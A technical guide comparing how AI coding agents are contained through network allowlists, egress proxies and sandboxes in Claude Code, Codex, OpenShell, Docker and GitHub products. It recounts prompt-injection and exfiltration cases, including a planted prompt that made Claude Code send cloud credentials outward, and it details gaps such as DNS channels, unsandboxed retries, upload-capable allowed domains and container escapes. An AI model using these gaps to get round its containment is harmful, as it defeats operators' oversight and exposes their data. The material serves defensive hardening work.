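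The proposal also sets a limit that applies whatever the budget. Within one session, an agent may not combine all three of material from strangers, private data, and a way to send data out or make changes. This limit is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it holds even if someone has misjudged what the task requires. But it would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception.

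Permissions that are too narrow are easier to notice than permissions that are too wide. If an agent lacks a tool it needs, the task fails or the user gets a request, whereas an unnecessary tool causes no visible problem until a mistake or an attack makes use of it. This is a reason to start with narrow permissions and widen them when the same need recurs in the log. But if every missing permission leads to a prompt, users will start approving requests without reading them. Somebody should regularly review the refusals and update the rules so that users don't have to answer the same request every day.

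## Allowlists for network traffic

Permission rules check a tool call before it runs. A network allowlist applies later, to the connections that running programs try to open, and works the same way whatever the model or the user intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. A proxy that refused unlisted destinations would have stopped the transfer.

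Agent products usually apply the list in an egress proxy, which is effective only if programs have no other route out.

### How a proxy decides

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, has some of the most detailed allowlist rules. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, its proxy allows a connection only if the policy has an entry for the hostname, the port and the program making the connection. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* adds that the destination and the program must match within the same entry. If one entry lets git reach a code host and another lets pip reach a package index, pip can't reach the code host.

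When an entry matches, the proxy looks up the hostname and refuses most internal addresses. Once the connection is open, the proxy can also check each web request against further rules.

Explicit denials override permissions, as in Claude Code's rules for commands. Docker's *Policies* states that a denial takes precedence no matter how specific the permission is, so an administrator can allow every subdomain of `example.com` and still deny `ads.example.com`.

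Even when the proxy refuses everything unlisted, denials are useful if a wildcard permits too much or somebody can approve new domains during the work. OpenAI's policy for its own engineers, described in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), allows expected sites, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and blocks the text-sharing site `pastebin.com` outright.

The same hostname pattern can mean different things in different products. The table compares Docker's rules with those in OpenAI's *Permissions*, NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* and GitHub's *Network Permissions*. The OpenAI page covers Codex on the user's own machine, and the GitHub page covers Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in automated jobs. A dash means the documentation does not define the pattern.

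| Pattern | Docker | Codex | GitHub Agentic Workflows | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | That host only | That host only | The host and all subdomains | That host only |
| `*.example.com` | Subdomains only | Subdomains only | The host and all subdomains | One level of subdomains |
| `**.example.com` | – | The host and all subdomains | – | All subdomains, but not the host |

An administrator who copies a list from one product to another may therefore allow more hosts than intended, or block some that the agent needs. GitHub's page also lists `raw.githubusercontent.com` as an example of a host covered by a rule for `github.com`, although it isn't a subdomain. Either the example is wrong or the firewall treats GitHub's own domains specially, so such a rule is worth testing before relying on it.

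OpenShell normally requires a port in every allowlist entry, while Docker makes it optional. Codex removes simple port numbers from its host patterns, so `example.com:443` appears to permit the same traffic as `example.com`.

OpenShell identifies the calling program by getting the location of its file from the operating system instead of relying on the name on the command line. It also computes a fingerprint of the file at first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. An allowlist entry can specify either the program that opened the connection or one that started that program.

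Rules that limit which programs can connect to a destination are much weaker when an allowed program is an interpreter, because it runs whatever script it receives. The default policy for one agent in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running agents in OpenShell, lets both pip and Python reach the Python Package Index. The policy blocks curl from connecting to the index, but a Python script that the agent has just written can still reach it.

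### What a proxy can check without decrypting

An HTTP request begins with a method, which indicates what the client wants done. GET fetches something, HEAD fetches only the information about it, and OPTIONS asks which methods the server accepts. POST sends data for the server to process, PUT and PATCH store or change something, and DELETE removes it. The path, which is the part of the web address after the hostname, follows the method. HTTPS encrypts both.

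| Test | Without decrypting TLS | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname | The name the client gives when it connects | Also the name in the request itself, for comparison |
| Port | Available | Available |
| Protocol | Whether the connection starts like TLS | The protocol inside TLS, if the proxy supports it |
| Method and path | Hidden | Available |
| Data sent | Only the amount | The contents |
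| Calling program | Available from the operating system | The same |

The last row applies only if the proxy works together with software on the agent's machine, as OpenShell's does. A separate proxy elsewhere on the network would receive no trustworthy information about the program. For unencrypted HTTP, a proxy can check every part of a request without decrypting anything.

Codex's local proxy has a limited mode that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. According to *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.3*, a republished copy of the proxy's code, the proxy must decrypt HTTPS to enforce this limit, and it blocks any HTTPS connection it doesn't decrypt. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) adds that limited mode also turns off SOCKS5, a proxy protocol that can carry any TCP traffic, because the proxy can't check whether an encrypted stream only reads data. Blocking traffic the proxy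 can't check makes the mode less convenient, but otherwise the limit would apply only to unencrypted HTTP.

The HTTP method reliably indicates what a request does only if the service follows the usual conventions. Many services use GraphQL, a query language in which a request to read something and a request to delete it can both be POSTs to the same address, differing only in the data sent. MCP calls also use POST, whatever the tool does. OpenShell therefore has separate rules for GraphQL and MCP. It can allow GraphQL requests that read data while refusing those that change it, and it can allow or refuse an MCP tool by name, though it can't yet check the tool's arguments.

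Allowing only read methods such as GET can also block harmless work. When git downloads code over HTTPS, it normally sends a POST request to tell the server which parts it needs. An administrator who wants to permit downloads has to allow that particular request, which is possible with OpenShell's path rules but not with a simple GET-only switch.

### Excluding telnet, SSH and ping

A proxy that forwards only web requests blocks other protocols without needing a separate rule for each. If the proxy is the agent's only connection to the outside, a telnet or SSH program in its environment cannot reach external servers.

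Docker's agent sandboxes allow some exceptions, but to permit SSH, the user has to add a rule with the other machine's IP address and port, such as `10.1.2.3:22`. A similar rule with port 23 would allow telnet to a single old router. Docker doesn't allow exceptions for UDP, which sends separate packets without setting up a connection, or for ICMP, which machines use for error messages and tests.

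OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that all internet traffic from Codex's cloud version passes through a web proxy. Ping, the usual program for testing whether a machine is reachable, uses ICMP. In *Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user with permissive network settings asked why a ping to Google failed. A reply pointed out that ping isn't an HTTP method and suggested fetching the page with curl. An agent can easily mistake this failure for a broken connection, so its instructions should mention that ping doesn't work.

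Permitted web traffic causes similar confusion. In another thread, *Codex internet access not working*, a user's test program could not reach a service on port 443. The suggested fix was to make the program use the proxy, because programs that ignore the proxy setting cannot connect at all.

An HTTPS proxy can carry other protocols if it doesn't inspect the tunnels it opens. In that case, only the rules on hosts and ports restrict what the agent can use. Local Codex is more open to other protocols than a web proxy, because its default settings include SOCKS5 for both TCP and UDP.

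NemoClaw's most permissive setting, the Personal tier, allows every program in the sandbox to connect to almost any address on ports 80 and 443. NVIDIA warns that the rule doesn't inspect traffic, so it doesn't limit these ports to HTTP or HTTPS. Telnet on its usual port 23 remains blocked, but programs can reach a telnet server on port 80. They can also reach any private service on either port, since the tier opens private addresses too. The agent can send files or credentials to a stranger's server on these ports without the operator receiving a prompt. NVIDIA recommends the tier only for trusted personal work with trusted data.

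### One policy and six requests

The following OpenShell policy permits only downloads from the npm registry, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It closely follows an example in NVIDIA's reference. The program npm downloads the packages, and node runs JavaScript, including npm.

```yaml
network_policies:
  package_downloads:
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/node
      - path: /usr/bin/npm
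    endpoints:
      - host: registry.npmjs.org
        port: 443
        allow_encoded_slash: true
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
        protocol: rest
```

The `rest` setting makes the proxy decrypt the connection and check each HTTP request. `read-only` permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The policy includes the line about slashes because some npm package names contain an encoded slash. It specifies port 443 rather than HTTPS, but the registry expects HTTPS on that port.

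The table assumes that the policy has no other entries and that all six requests come from inside the sandbox.

| Request | Result | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| npm downloads a package with GET | Allowed | The entry matches, and `read-only` includes GET |
| npm publishes a package to the registry with PUT | Refused | `read-only` does not include PUT |
| npm requests a file from an unlisted site | Refused unless the operator approves it | Default refusal, because no entry has that host |
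| A telnet program connects to `10.0.0.5` on port 23 | Refused unless the operator approves it | Default refusal, because no entry has that address |
| An SSH program connects to `github.com` on port 22 | Refused unless the operator approves it | Default refusal, because no entry has that host |
| ping tests any address | Fails | No route, because entries can open only TCP ports |

The telnet request never reaches the check for private addresses, because OpenShell applies that check only after an entry has allowed the connection.

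Omitting one line from an entry in the file can leave its restrictions unenforced. NVIDIA's published example has no `enforcement` line in its npm entry, so the proxy defaults to `audit` mode, which logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. An attempt to publish a package would therefore reach the registry, even though the entry is marked `read-only`. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to find out which requests the agent needs, then switching to `enforce`. That is sensible for a trial with harmless data, but the switch is easy to forget because the agent works without it.

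Removing `protocol` and the settings that depend on it would also let the upload through. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the proxy would then no longer limit methods or paths, though the pages are inconsistent about whether it would still decrypt the connection. Adding curl to the list of programs would let the agent download packages without npm. That is probably harmless here, but allowing curl would matter for a site that accepts uploads.

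A policy this narrow also blocks the agent from reaching its own model if the harness runs inside the sandbox. The administrator then has to allow the model provider's address, which creates a second destination for data. Docker warns that an example policy permitting only package sites and a code host would block access to the model in the same way.

### How the published designs compare

The designs differ most in how they treat the second of the six requests, an upload to an allowed site.

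| Product | Starting point | What rules can specify | Ways to restrict uploads to an allowed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | No internet access for the agent | Domains and HTTP methods | Permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS |
| Codex on the user's machine | No network access for commands | Hosts, and full or limited mode | Use limited mode |
| Claude Code | Prompts for new domains | Domains | Add a separate decrypting proxy |
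| GitHub Copilot coding agent | A recommended list | Domains, or web addresses with a path | Permit only certain paths |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Basic infrastructure sites | Domains, HTTP or HTTPS, and optionally paths | Permit only certain paths, with decryption |
| Docker sandboxes | The user picks one of three policies | Hosts, addresses and ports | None in the standard network rules |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Nothing allowed | Hosts, ports, programs, methods and paths | Set methods and paths for each site |

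**Codex cloud** runs the project's setup scripts with full internet access, then turns that access off before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three preset allowlists for users who turn it back on. One is empty, one permits everything, and one, named "Common dependencies", has 71 domains for downloading software. "Common dependencies" is a reasonable starting point, but it includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `google.com`, where outsiders can publish material and account holders can store data. OpenAI acknowledges finding the right domains may take trial and error.

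OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report that asks the agent to run a command. The command sends the project's latest commit message, a note describing a change to the code, to an outsider's server. Either of the product's limits would stop this, because the server is not on the allowlist and the command uses POST. Using both protects against more attacks, since an attacker could choose a listed site instead and the limit on POST would still block the command.

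**GitHub** has two separate firewalls, one of which is for Copilot's coding agent. According to GitHub's guide, a rule in this firewall can permit a whole domain or only one path on it, such as the packages for a single project. When the firewall blocks a request, it reports the address and the command responsible in the pull request, the page where developers review the agent's changes. Developers are more likely to see the report there than in a log. The firewall covers only programs started through the agent's shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

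In Agentic Workflows, when the agent runs on Copilot, a rule can begin with `https://` or `http://` to permit only that protocol. This restriction doesn't make the site itself trustworthy, but an HTTPS-only rule does prevent the agent from sending a password unencrypted to a site that still offers plain HTTP. An HTTP-only rule is for old systems that don't support HTTPS, and it should name a single host.

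The allowlist in Agentic Workflows also applies to the agent's written output. The system replaces any link to a domain that is not on the list with "(redacted)". This helps prevent leaks that a network rule alone would not stop, since a person could later click a link that has data in its address.

NVIDIA offers the most fine-grained control, but its presets don't always use it. *NemoClaw Security Controls, Risks, and Posture Profiles* says that the npm preset lets registry traffic through without inspection, for compatibility with a part of Node 22. NemoClaw's default tier includes that preset. The equivalent preset for Python packages does restrict HTTP methods.

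Permissions in NemoClaw also accumulate, because every allowlist entry adds permissions and only a denial takes them away. An older preset for the package manager Homebrew permits unrestricted access to a GitHub site for raw files, and a newer one permits only GET and HEAD requests. Adding the newer preset does not narrow the older one, so the administrator has to remove the older one first.

All these products apply a standing list to a user, a project or a sandbox. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, describes a production system at V7, an AI company, that sets the list for each run. The agent's proxy address contains a short-lived token that identifies the customer and the run's rights, and the proxy checks it on every new HTTPS connection. An agent that only needs to read documentation can then have a much shorter list than one that installs software. This seems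 the better design for a company that runs many agents on different tasks, though it requires software to issue the tokens and somebody to decide what access each kind of task needs.

### Allowed sites that accept uploads

An allowlist controls where data goes, but many useful sites accept data from anyone with an account. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` gives access to everything on it, including other users' content. OpenAI also notes that its domain rules don't establish whether an allowed site is trustworthy.

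Anthropic discovered this weakness in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The agent can't function without Anthropic's service, so the service's address was on the allowlist. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload other files to that address using an attacker's account. The proxy checked the destination and let the files through, as its rules required.

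Anthropic now treats adding a domain to the allowlist as permission to use every function the domain offers. Its fix was a proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's own service and accepts only requests with the token issued for the current session. The proxy runs inside the agent's virtual machine because requests from Cowork look like any other customer's once they reach Anthropic's servers.

This solution is possible because the service's owner knows what a legitimate request contains. For other sites, an administrator can use more general restrictions. Limiting the URL path can confine the agent to one project, and limiting the HTTP methods can prevent most uploads. But even a GET request sends the site a URL that may contain data, so limiting methods can't prevent every disclosure.

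Access to a code host needs rules about what the agent may do there. Anthropic runs a separate proxy for git in the web version of Claude Code. The agent's git program logs in to that proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks details such as the branch (a separate line of changes within the project) and adds the real GitHub login only if they are correct. The agent can publish its work to the intended branch but can't use the same connection to send the code to somebody else's project.

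Each of these checks requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which can make programs fail. simedw's team had to set five variables to make programs accept the proxy's certificate, because programming languages look for certificates in different places. If one variable is missing, some program fails with an error. An agent may respond by turning off certificate checks, and may write that change into the project's code. Programs that accept only one particular certificate fail no matter how the administrator configures the machine.

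OpenShell lets an administrator exempt such programs, but it then doesn't inspect their traffic. V7 also had to fix problems that had little to do with security, such as agents that waited indefinitely after a connection died.

A decrypting proxy can also introduce flaws of its own. It handles passwords and private files in readable form, so a break-in there could be worse than one in the sandbox. Anthropic found that the established software in its containment systems, such as the virtual machine layer, was dependable, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself was the part that failed. An organisation with little experience in this area should probably use an established proxy and decrypt only the traffic that needs detailed rules.

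### Hostnames and name lookups

Claude Code's standard proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it relies on the hostname the client supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to present an allowed name and reach a different site, and suggests a decrypting proxy for users who need stronger protection. When OpenShell decrypts a connection, it requires the name in the HTTP request to match the destination it approved. This check doesn't help if the approved site itself forwards requests elsewhere, as the package service did in OpenAI's internal runs.

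Blocking connections to unlisted sites doesn't keep data in the sandbox unless name lookups are restricted too. The name in a lookup can contain data, and it leaves the sandbox even if the proxy later refuses the connection, as in the coding-agent flaw that Christodorescu and colleagues describe.

Wildcards can reopen this channel. In OpenShell, the sandbox answers lookups for any name covered by an entry for a database or other non-HTTP service. An entry for `*.example.com` therefore lets a program look up any name of that form. NVIDIA recommends exact hostnames for such entries.

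V7 removes DNS from the sandbox altogether. Programs send the proxy a hostname, and the proxy looks it up only after checking the list. The firewall drops all UDP traffic, including ordinary lookups, and the proxy's own address is in a local file so that programs can find it. Because the proxy connects to the same address it has just checked, a site also can't pass the check with one address and then switch to another. Programs such as Claude Code need a setting that makes them leave lookups to the proxy. For an agent that uses only the web, this small amount of configuration is worth it to close the DNS channel.

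### A project that changed its default

One open-source project, which provides a sandbox that keeps users' credentials away from Claude Code, initially decided against filtering network traffic. Many of its users work with laboratory equipment. gilesknap's *Leave network egress open; egress filtering is out of scope* (2026), a design record dated 11 May, argued that the tool's job was to protect credentials and that the agent needs Anthropic's service and code hosts anyway. It said that anyone who wanted a network filter could put one around the container the tool runs in. The record accepted that an agent could reach internal services and advised against keeping a credential service on the same machine.

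The project changed its default on 18 June. gilesknap's *Jail Claude’s egress in a per-process netns with a routing allowlist* (2026) says the main concern was an agent reaching laboratory devices that still had their default passwords. Some of these control motors, so a hostile session could cause physical harm. Data loss was a lesser concern because the sandbox already hid the credentials and the code was public.

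The new default blocks private addresses except the few the network needs to function and any devices the administrator permits. gilesknap's *Configure the network egress jail* states that the public internet and name lookups remain available. The project therefore still accepts the risk that most products' allowlists are meant to reduce.

The project filters traffic by address rather than hostname because its users' devices have no names, only numeric addresses. The devices also communicate over UDP and change ports as they work, so a web proxy can't carry their traffic. The permitted addresses are in a system file that the agent can't edit.

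The change also made the tool harder to use. Claude can no longer discover devices by broadcasting a request to the whole local network, so users have to give it the devices' addresses. The tool also needs access to a networking feature of the host, and won't start without it unless the user turns the filter off. The project chose this over letting the tool run unprotected without warning. That is the right choice where a mistake could move machinery. A programmer with no such equipment may reasonably turn the filter off, but should first check whether any databases or control panels on the same network accept connections without a login.

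## Sandboxes that enforce the network rules

A proxy can apply an allowlist only to traffic that reaches it. Users commonly direct programs to a proxy by setting environment variables such as `HTTP_PROXY`, but the operating system doesn't force programs to read them. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, curl, pip, npm and git follow these variables, while Node.js's built-in `fetch()` function ignores them by default. A program that ignores the variables connects directly, so the proxy has no record of the connection.

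*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by Wiesen, describes a first version of OpenAI's sandbox that needed no administrator rights. That version pointed the proxy variables at a dead address, so that programs following them would fail to connect, and put dummy versions of the SSH programs ahead of the real ones. Wiesen calls this protection "only advisory" because even well-intentioned programs sometimes ignore the variables or have their own networking code.

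The Windows firewall can enforce a block, but its rules apply to a user or a program. A rule for the user would have cut off the developer as well, and a rule for Codex would not have covered the git and Python processes it starts. So Codex now runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks all outbound connections from one of them. Creating the accounts and rules requires administrator rights. Where company policy prevents this, Codex can fall back on a mode that OpenAI describes as weaker, which still relies on environment variables. Administrators should check which mode their machines use.

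### Making the proxy the only way out

A sandbox can force a program to use the proxy by removing the program's network connection and leaving only an opening to the proxy. On Linux, the kernel (the core of the operating system) can place a process in a network namespace, which has its own network interfaces, addresses and routes. The sandbox software creates a namespace with no link to the outside. It then provides a Unix socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine that usually appears as a file. The proxy listens at the other end, outside the sandbox.

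Programs still need the proxy variables to find the opening, but a program that ignores them now fails to connect instead of bypassing the proxy.

Containers and virtual machines can use the same arrangement. Docker can start a container with no network and share only the proxy's socket with it. A virtual machine can run without a network card and reach the proxy through vsock, a direct channel to its host. In a container set up this way, ordinary name lookups also fail, which closes the DNS channel described earlier.

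### What each mechanism shares with the host

**Bubblewrap** is a small Linux program that creates namespaces for files, processes and the network without administrator rights. Claude Code and Codex both use it. A command run under bubblewrap gets its own view of the machine, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. Some systems restrict bubblewrap, including Ubuntu 24.04 and later, where the default policy stops it from creating namespaces until an administrator adds an exception.

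**Seatbelt** is part of macOS, so users don't have to install anything. It applies a list of rules to a process and its children. The process shares the host's kernel and network, but Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Anthropic calls its sandbox's overhead minimal but gives no measurement. Compatibility is a bigger problem, since git cannot use SSH through the Mac sandbox and some cloud tools fail when they check certificates.

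**Landlock and seccomp** are Linux kernel features that restrict a process without giving it a separate view of the machine. Landlock limits which files the process can open and which TCP ports it can use. It doesn't filter by hostname, so a rule that permits port 443 would allow connections to any server on that port. Seccomp filters system calls. It can block a kind of call or hold the call while another program, the supervisor, decides whether to allow it.

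*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock with a supervisor. Landlock handles fixed rules by itself, and the supervisor handles rules that depend on the destination. When a program tries to connect, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program cannot change the address between the check and the connection.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and starting the same command in Docker took about 44 times as long. Redis ran at practically full speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of full speed in Docker. Checking destinations slowed messages down because each one had to pass through the supervisor. A short exchange between two local programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a negligible delay compared with the time a web request takes. Sandlock passed all ten of its tests, which compared permitted actions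 with forbidden ones but did not include attacks on the kernel.

**Containers** combine namespaces with a packaged set of files, so an agent can have a complete working environment. They still share the host's kernel. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* gives the example of a flaw in how the kernel reads network packets, which would affect every container on the machine.

**gVisor** runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself, so the agent's code has much less contact with the host's kernel. Anthropic reports that gVisor causes almost no slowdown for pure computation, but that simple system calls take about twice as long and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, found a milder effect. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds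 to each new connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads, while a reply from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. gVisor would hardly slow an agent that mostly calls web services, but it might slow one that compiles large programs.

**Virtual machines** each have their own kernel but share the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs them. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker, a hypervisor that simulates few devices, because it starts virtual machines fast enough to give every job its own. Simulating few devices also leaves less code for an attacker to exploit.

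| Mechanism | Shared with the host | Approximate startup time |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp, in Sandlock | Kernel | 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap | Kernel | 30 ms |
| Seatbelt | Kernel and network | No figure |
| Firecracker virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | 100 ms |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | 200 ms |
| Docker container | Kernel | 300 ms |

The startup times come from Wang and Zheng, who describe benchmarks only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other times are rougher estimates. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's startup time in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

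Agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines through bugs and faulty configurations, as Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Airlock*. Their system puts the agent in one virtual machine and the software that enforces its rules in another, so an agent that takes over its own machine still cannot change the rules.

They compared this design with a single virtual machine on 12 tasks, running each six times. Local tool calls took 23% longer, but whole tasks took only 7% longer, because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. The 7% is uncertain, since the agents happened to take slightly more steps with Airlock. The baseline was already a virtual machine, so these figures don't include any slowdown from moving an agent into one.

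For most agents, then, speed is a weak reason to avoid stronger isolation, and compatibility is a better one. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five sandboxes, including its own, that run coding agents in small virtual machines on a Mac. Two passed 19 of 23 tests of ordinary capabilities, and the other three passed 12.

Virtual machines also hide the agent's activity from a company's security software. Customers of Claude Cowork complained about this to Anthropic, which now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards. Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

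Bubblewrap or Seatbelt is usually enough for a developer who supervises an agent on familiar code. A company that runs strangers' code for many customers on one machine should use virtual machines, as Wang and Zheng recommend.

### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Claude Code's command sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. It runs on macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux. The details here come from Anthropic's documentation as of version 2.1.285.

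When the model requests a shell command, Claude Code starts it inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Any process the command starts inherits the same limits. The proxy runs on the user's machine outside the sandbox, so the command cannot alter it.

Whether a command can connect also depends on the protocol. Curl, npm and git over HTTPS work once the user has allowed the host. Plain SSH and most database programs ignore the proxy variables, so they fail even if the host is on the list. UDP traffic and ping cannot leave the sandbox. On Linux, however, git can use SSH through the proxy to any host that the user allowed for web traffic, because an allowlist entry without a port number allows every port on that host.

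By default, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys.

### Why file and network limits depend on each other

If a command can read the user's SSH keys and connect to any server, it can send the keys to a stranger. A network allowlist reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because some allowed sites accept uploads. The user should also block access to files and environment variables that hold secrets. Claude Code has a setting for this, but it protects only the files and variables the user lists.

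File limits also protect the network limits. Suppose a command has no network access but can write anywhere on the computer. It could add code to a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, such as the script a terminal runs when it opens. The added code would then run with the user's normal network access.

Claude Code therefore blocks changes to certain files even inside the project folder, including terminal startup scripts, scripts that git runs automatically and its own settings. Permission rules cannot lift this protection, but turning off file isolation removes it. Anthropic warns that a command could then widen its own access the next time it runs.

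A network exception can weaken the file limits in the same way. On a Mac, one setting lets commands connect to every service on the user's machine. If one of these services is a debugger that requires no login, it could act for the command outside the sandbox.

### What the command sandbox leaves out

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. A sandbox rule that keeps commands from reading a password file doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of domains doesn't limit the fetch tool. The administrator has to write separate permission rules for both tools.

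Local MCP servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. An MCP server for routers, like those described earlier, can therefore open SSH sessions from a machine where sandboxed commands cannot. When Claude operates applications on the screen, known as computer use, it works on the user's real desktop and needs permission for each application.

The user can cover most of these gaps by running all of Claude Code inside a boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several ways to do this, including containers, virtual machines and a separate program called the sandbox runtime, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire process. Anthropic considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for unattended work. However, a router server that needs plain SSH would stop working in the sandbox runtime.

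### When the sandbox does not start, or a command leaves it

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the computer lacks bubblewrap or runs an unsupported system. According to the May 2026 version of the documentation, it shows a warning first. This is convenient for a developer who is watching, but in an automated job the warning may go unread. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit instead.

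The sandbox runtime, by contrast, starts with no network access and very limited write access if its standard settings file is missing. This is safer, but Anthropic warns that a normal start doesn't prove the runtime has loaded the user's settings.

Commands can also run outside a working sandbox. When a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, the model can ask to rerun it outside. In the ordinary interactive mode the user gets a prompt, and in auto mode a classifier decides. But according to Anthropic, if a permission rule already allows the command, that rule also approves the retry without a prompt. A user who has allowed all curl commands has therefore also allowed curl to run without the network limits.

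An organisation that relies on the sandbox can close both gaps in its managed settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last line turns off the retry. Commands on a separate exclusion list still run outside the sandbox, so the administrator should keep that list short. Commands that the developer types usually do too, which is reasonable because the developer could type them in any other terminal.

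When a sandboxed command requests an unlisted site, Claude Code normally prompts the user, but in the mode that skips all permission prompts, it allows the connection. A user who chooses that mode because the sandbox seems to make it safe may have no effective allowlist. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted sites in every mode.

Anthropic initially avoided such exceptions in Claude Cowork by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, with no outside process that could let a command out. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not respond. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside.

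### Local sockets that control the host

The Unix socket that connects a sandbox to its proxy is harmless because the proxy does only one job. Other programs also accept requests through Unix sockets, and some of them can do far more. These connections don't use the network, so removing the sandbox's network access does not block them.

The best-known example is the socket that controls Docker. Docker can start containers with access to the host's files, so a command that can use this socket can effectively access the whole host. A sandbox that lets an agent use the socket offers little protection, however strict its other rules are.

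On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional seccomp filter to block Unix sockets, so an administrator should confirm that the filter is installed. The network proxy in OpenAI's Codex has a list of permitted Unix sockets, which is empty by default. A separate setting, with "dangerously" in its name, permits all Unix sockets.

Developers sometimes have good reason to give an agent Docker, for example to test a program that runs in several containers. Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and the documented workaround is to run selected ones outside it with the user's full access. A virtual machine with its own copy of Docker is better for regular use, because the agent can control the containers inside the virtual machine without controlling the host. Anthropic notes that Docker's agent sandboxes work this way.

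### Checking that a restriction works

In Claude Code, an empty list of allowed domains means no site has been approved yet, but in Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, a setting with the same name allows every site when empty. An administrator who copied an empty list from Claude Code to Cortex Code could accidentally remove a restriction and receive no error.

A few ordinary commands would reveal this. In Claude Code, the operator should have the agent run them, because commands the operator types usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude Code offers to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the operator should decline.

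| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Use curl to fetch a page from an allowed site | The page arrives |
| Use curl to fetch a page from an unlisted site | The proxy refuses, or the user gets a prompt |
| Fetch the unlisted page from a short script | The same refusal or prompt |
| Use plain SSH to connect to an allowed host | The connection fails |
| Create an empty file in the home folder | The system refuses, unless that folder is writable |
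| Read a harmless test file that the settings block | The system refuses |

The SSH check is the most informative network check because SSH ignores the proxy variables. If an SSH connection succeeds, the machine isn't enforcing the proxy setting. The script also checks that child processes inherit the limits.

A failed connection can also mean that the site is down or the network is broken. The operator can rule out these causes by running the same commands in an ordinary terminal, where they should succeed. The first check serves a similar purpose, since a sandbox that blocks everything would pass all the others.

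The `codex sandbox` command runs any program under Codex's sandbox without involving the model. This makes tests easier to repeat, because a model may refuse a request or change the command. On a Mac, Codex also has an option to record what the sandbox denied.

The operator should also launch Claude Code on a spare machine without bubblewrap to test what happens when the sandbox cannot start. With `failIfUnavailable` on, Claude Code should exit.

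The checks are worth repeating after updates. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after the user had turned it off in their own settings. These checks can't find unknown flaws in the kernel or the hypervisor, so regular security updates are also needed.

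## Training and testing models without live internet access

The strictest way to limit an agent's network access is to give it no live internet. Developers do this mainly while training and testing models, when they know least about how a model will behave. Much of that training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and software adjusts it to favour the attempts that scored well. Some tasks involve searching the web or installing software, so the developer has to supply substitutes for the live internet.

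OpenAI announced on 23 October 2026 that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the models use a stored version of the web instead. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI's reasons were the current limits of monitoring systems, internet security and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended).

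### What an offline environment contains

The developer saves a large collection of web pages in advance and builds a search index for it. The model's search tool queries that index, and its fetch tool returns the saved copy of a page. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) describes OpenAI's environment this way and explains that the company kept tasks that use the web because models need practice in finding information, operating websites and using software tools. Without that practice, their training would have little in common with their later work.

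An offline environment needs a separate store of software packages. If an agent has to install Flask, the store must contain Flask and every library it depends on, in compatible versions. A fixed copy is safer than a service that fetches missing packages on request, because that service needs its own internet connection. A shared package service was the weak point in OpenAI's internal runs.

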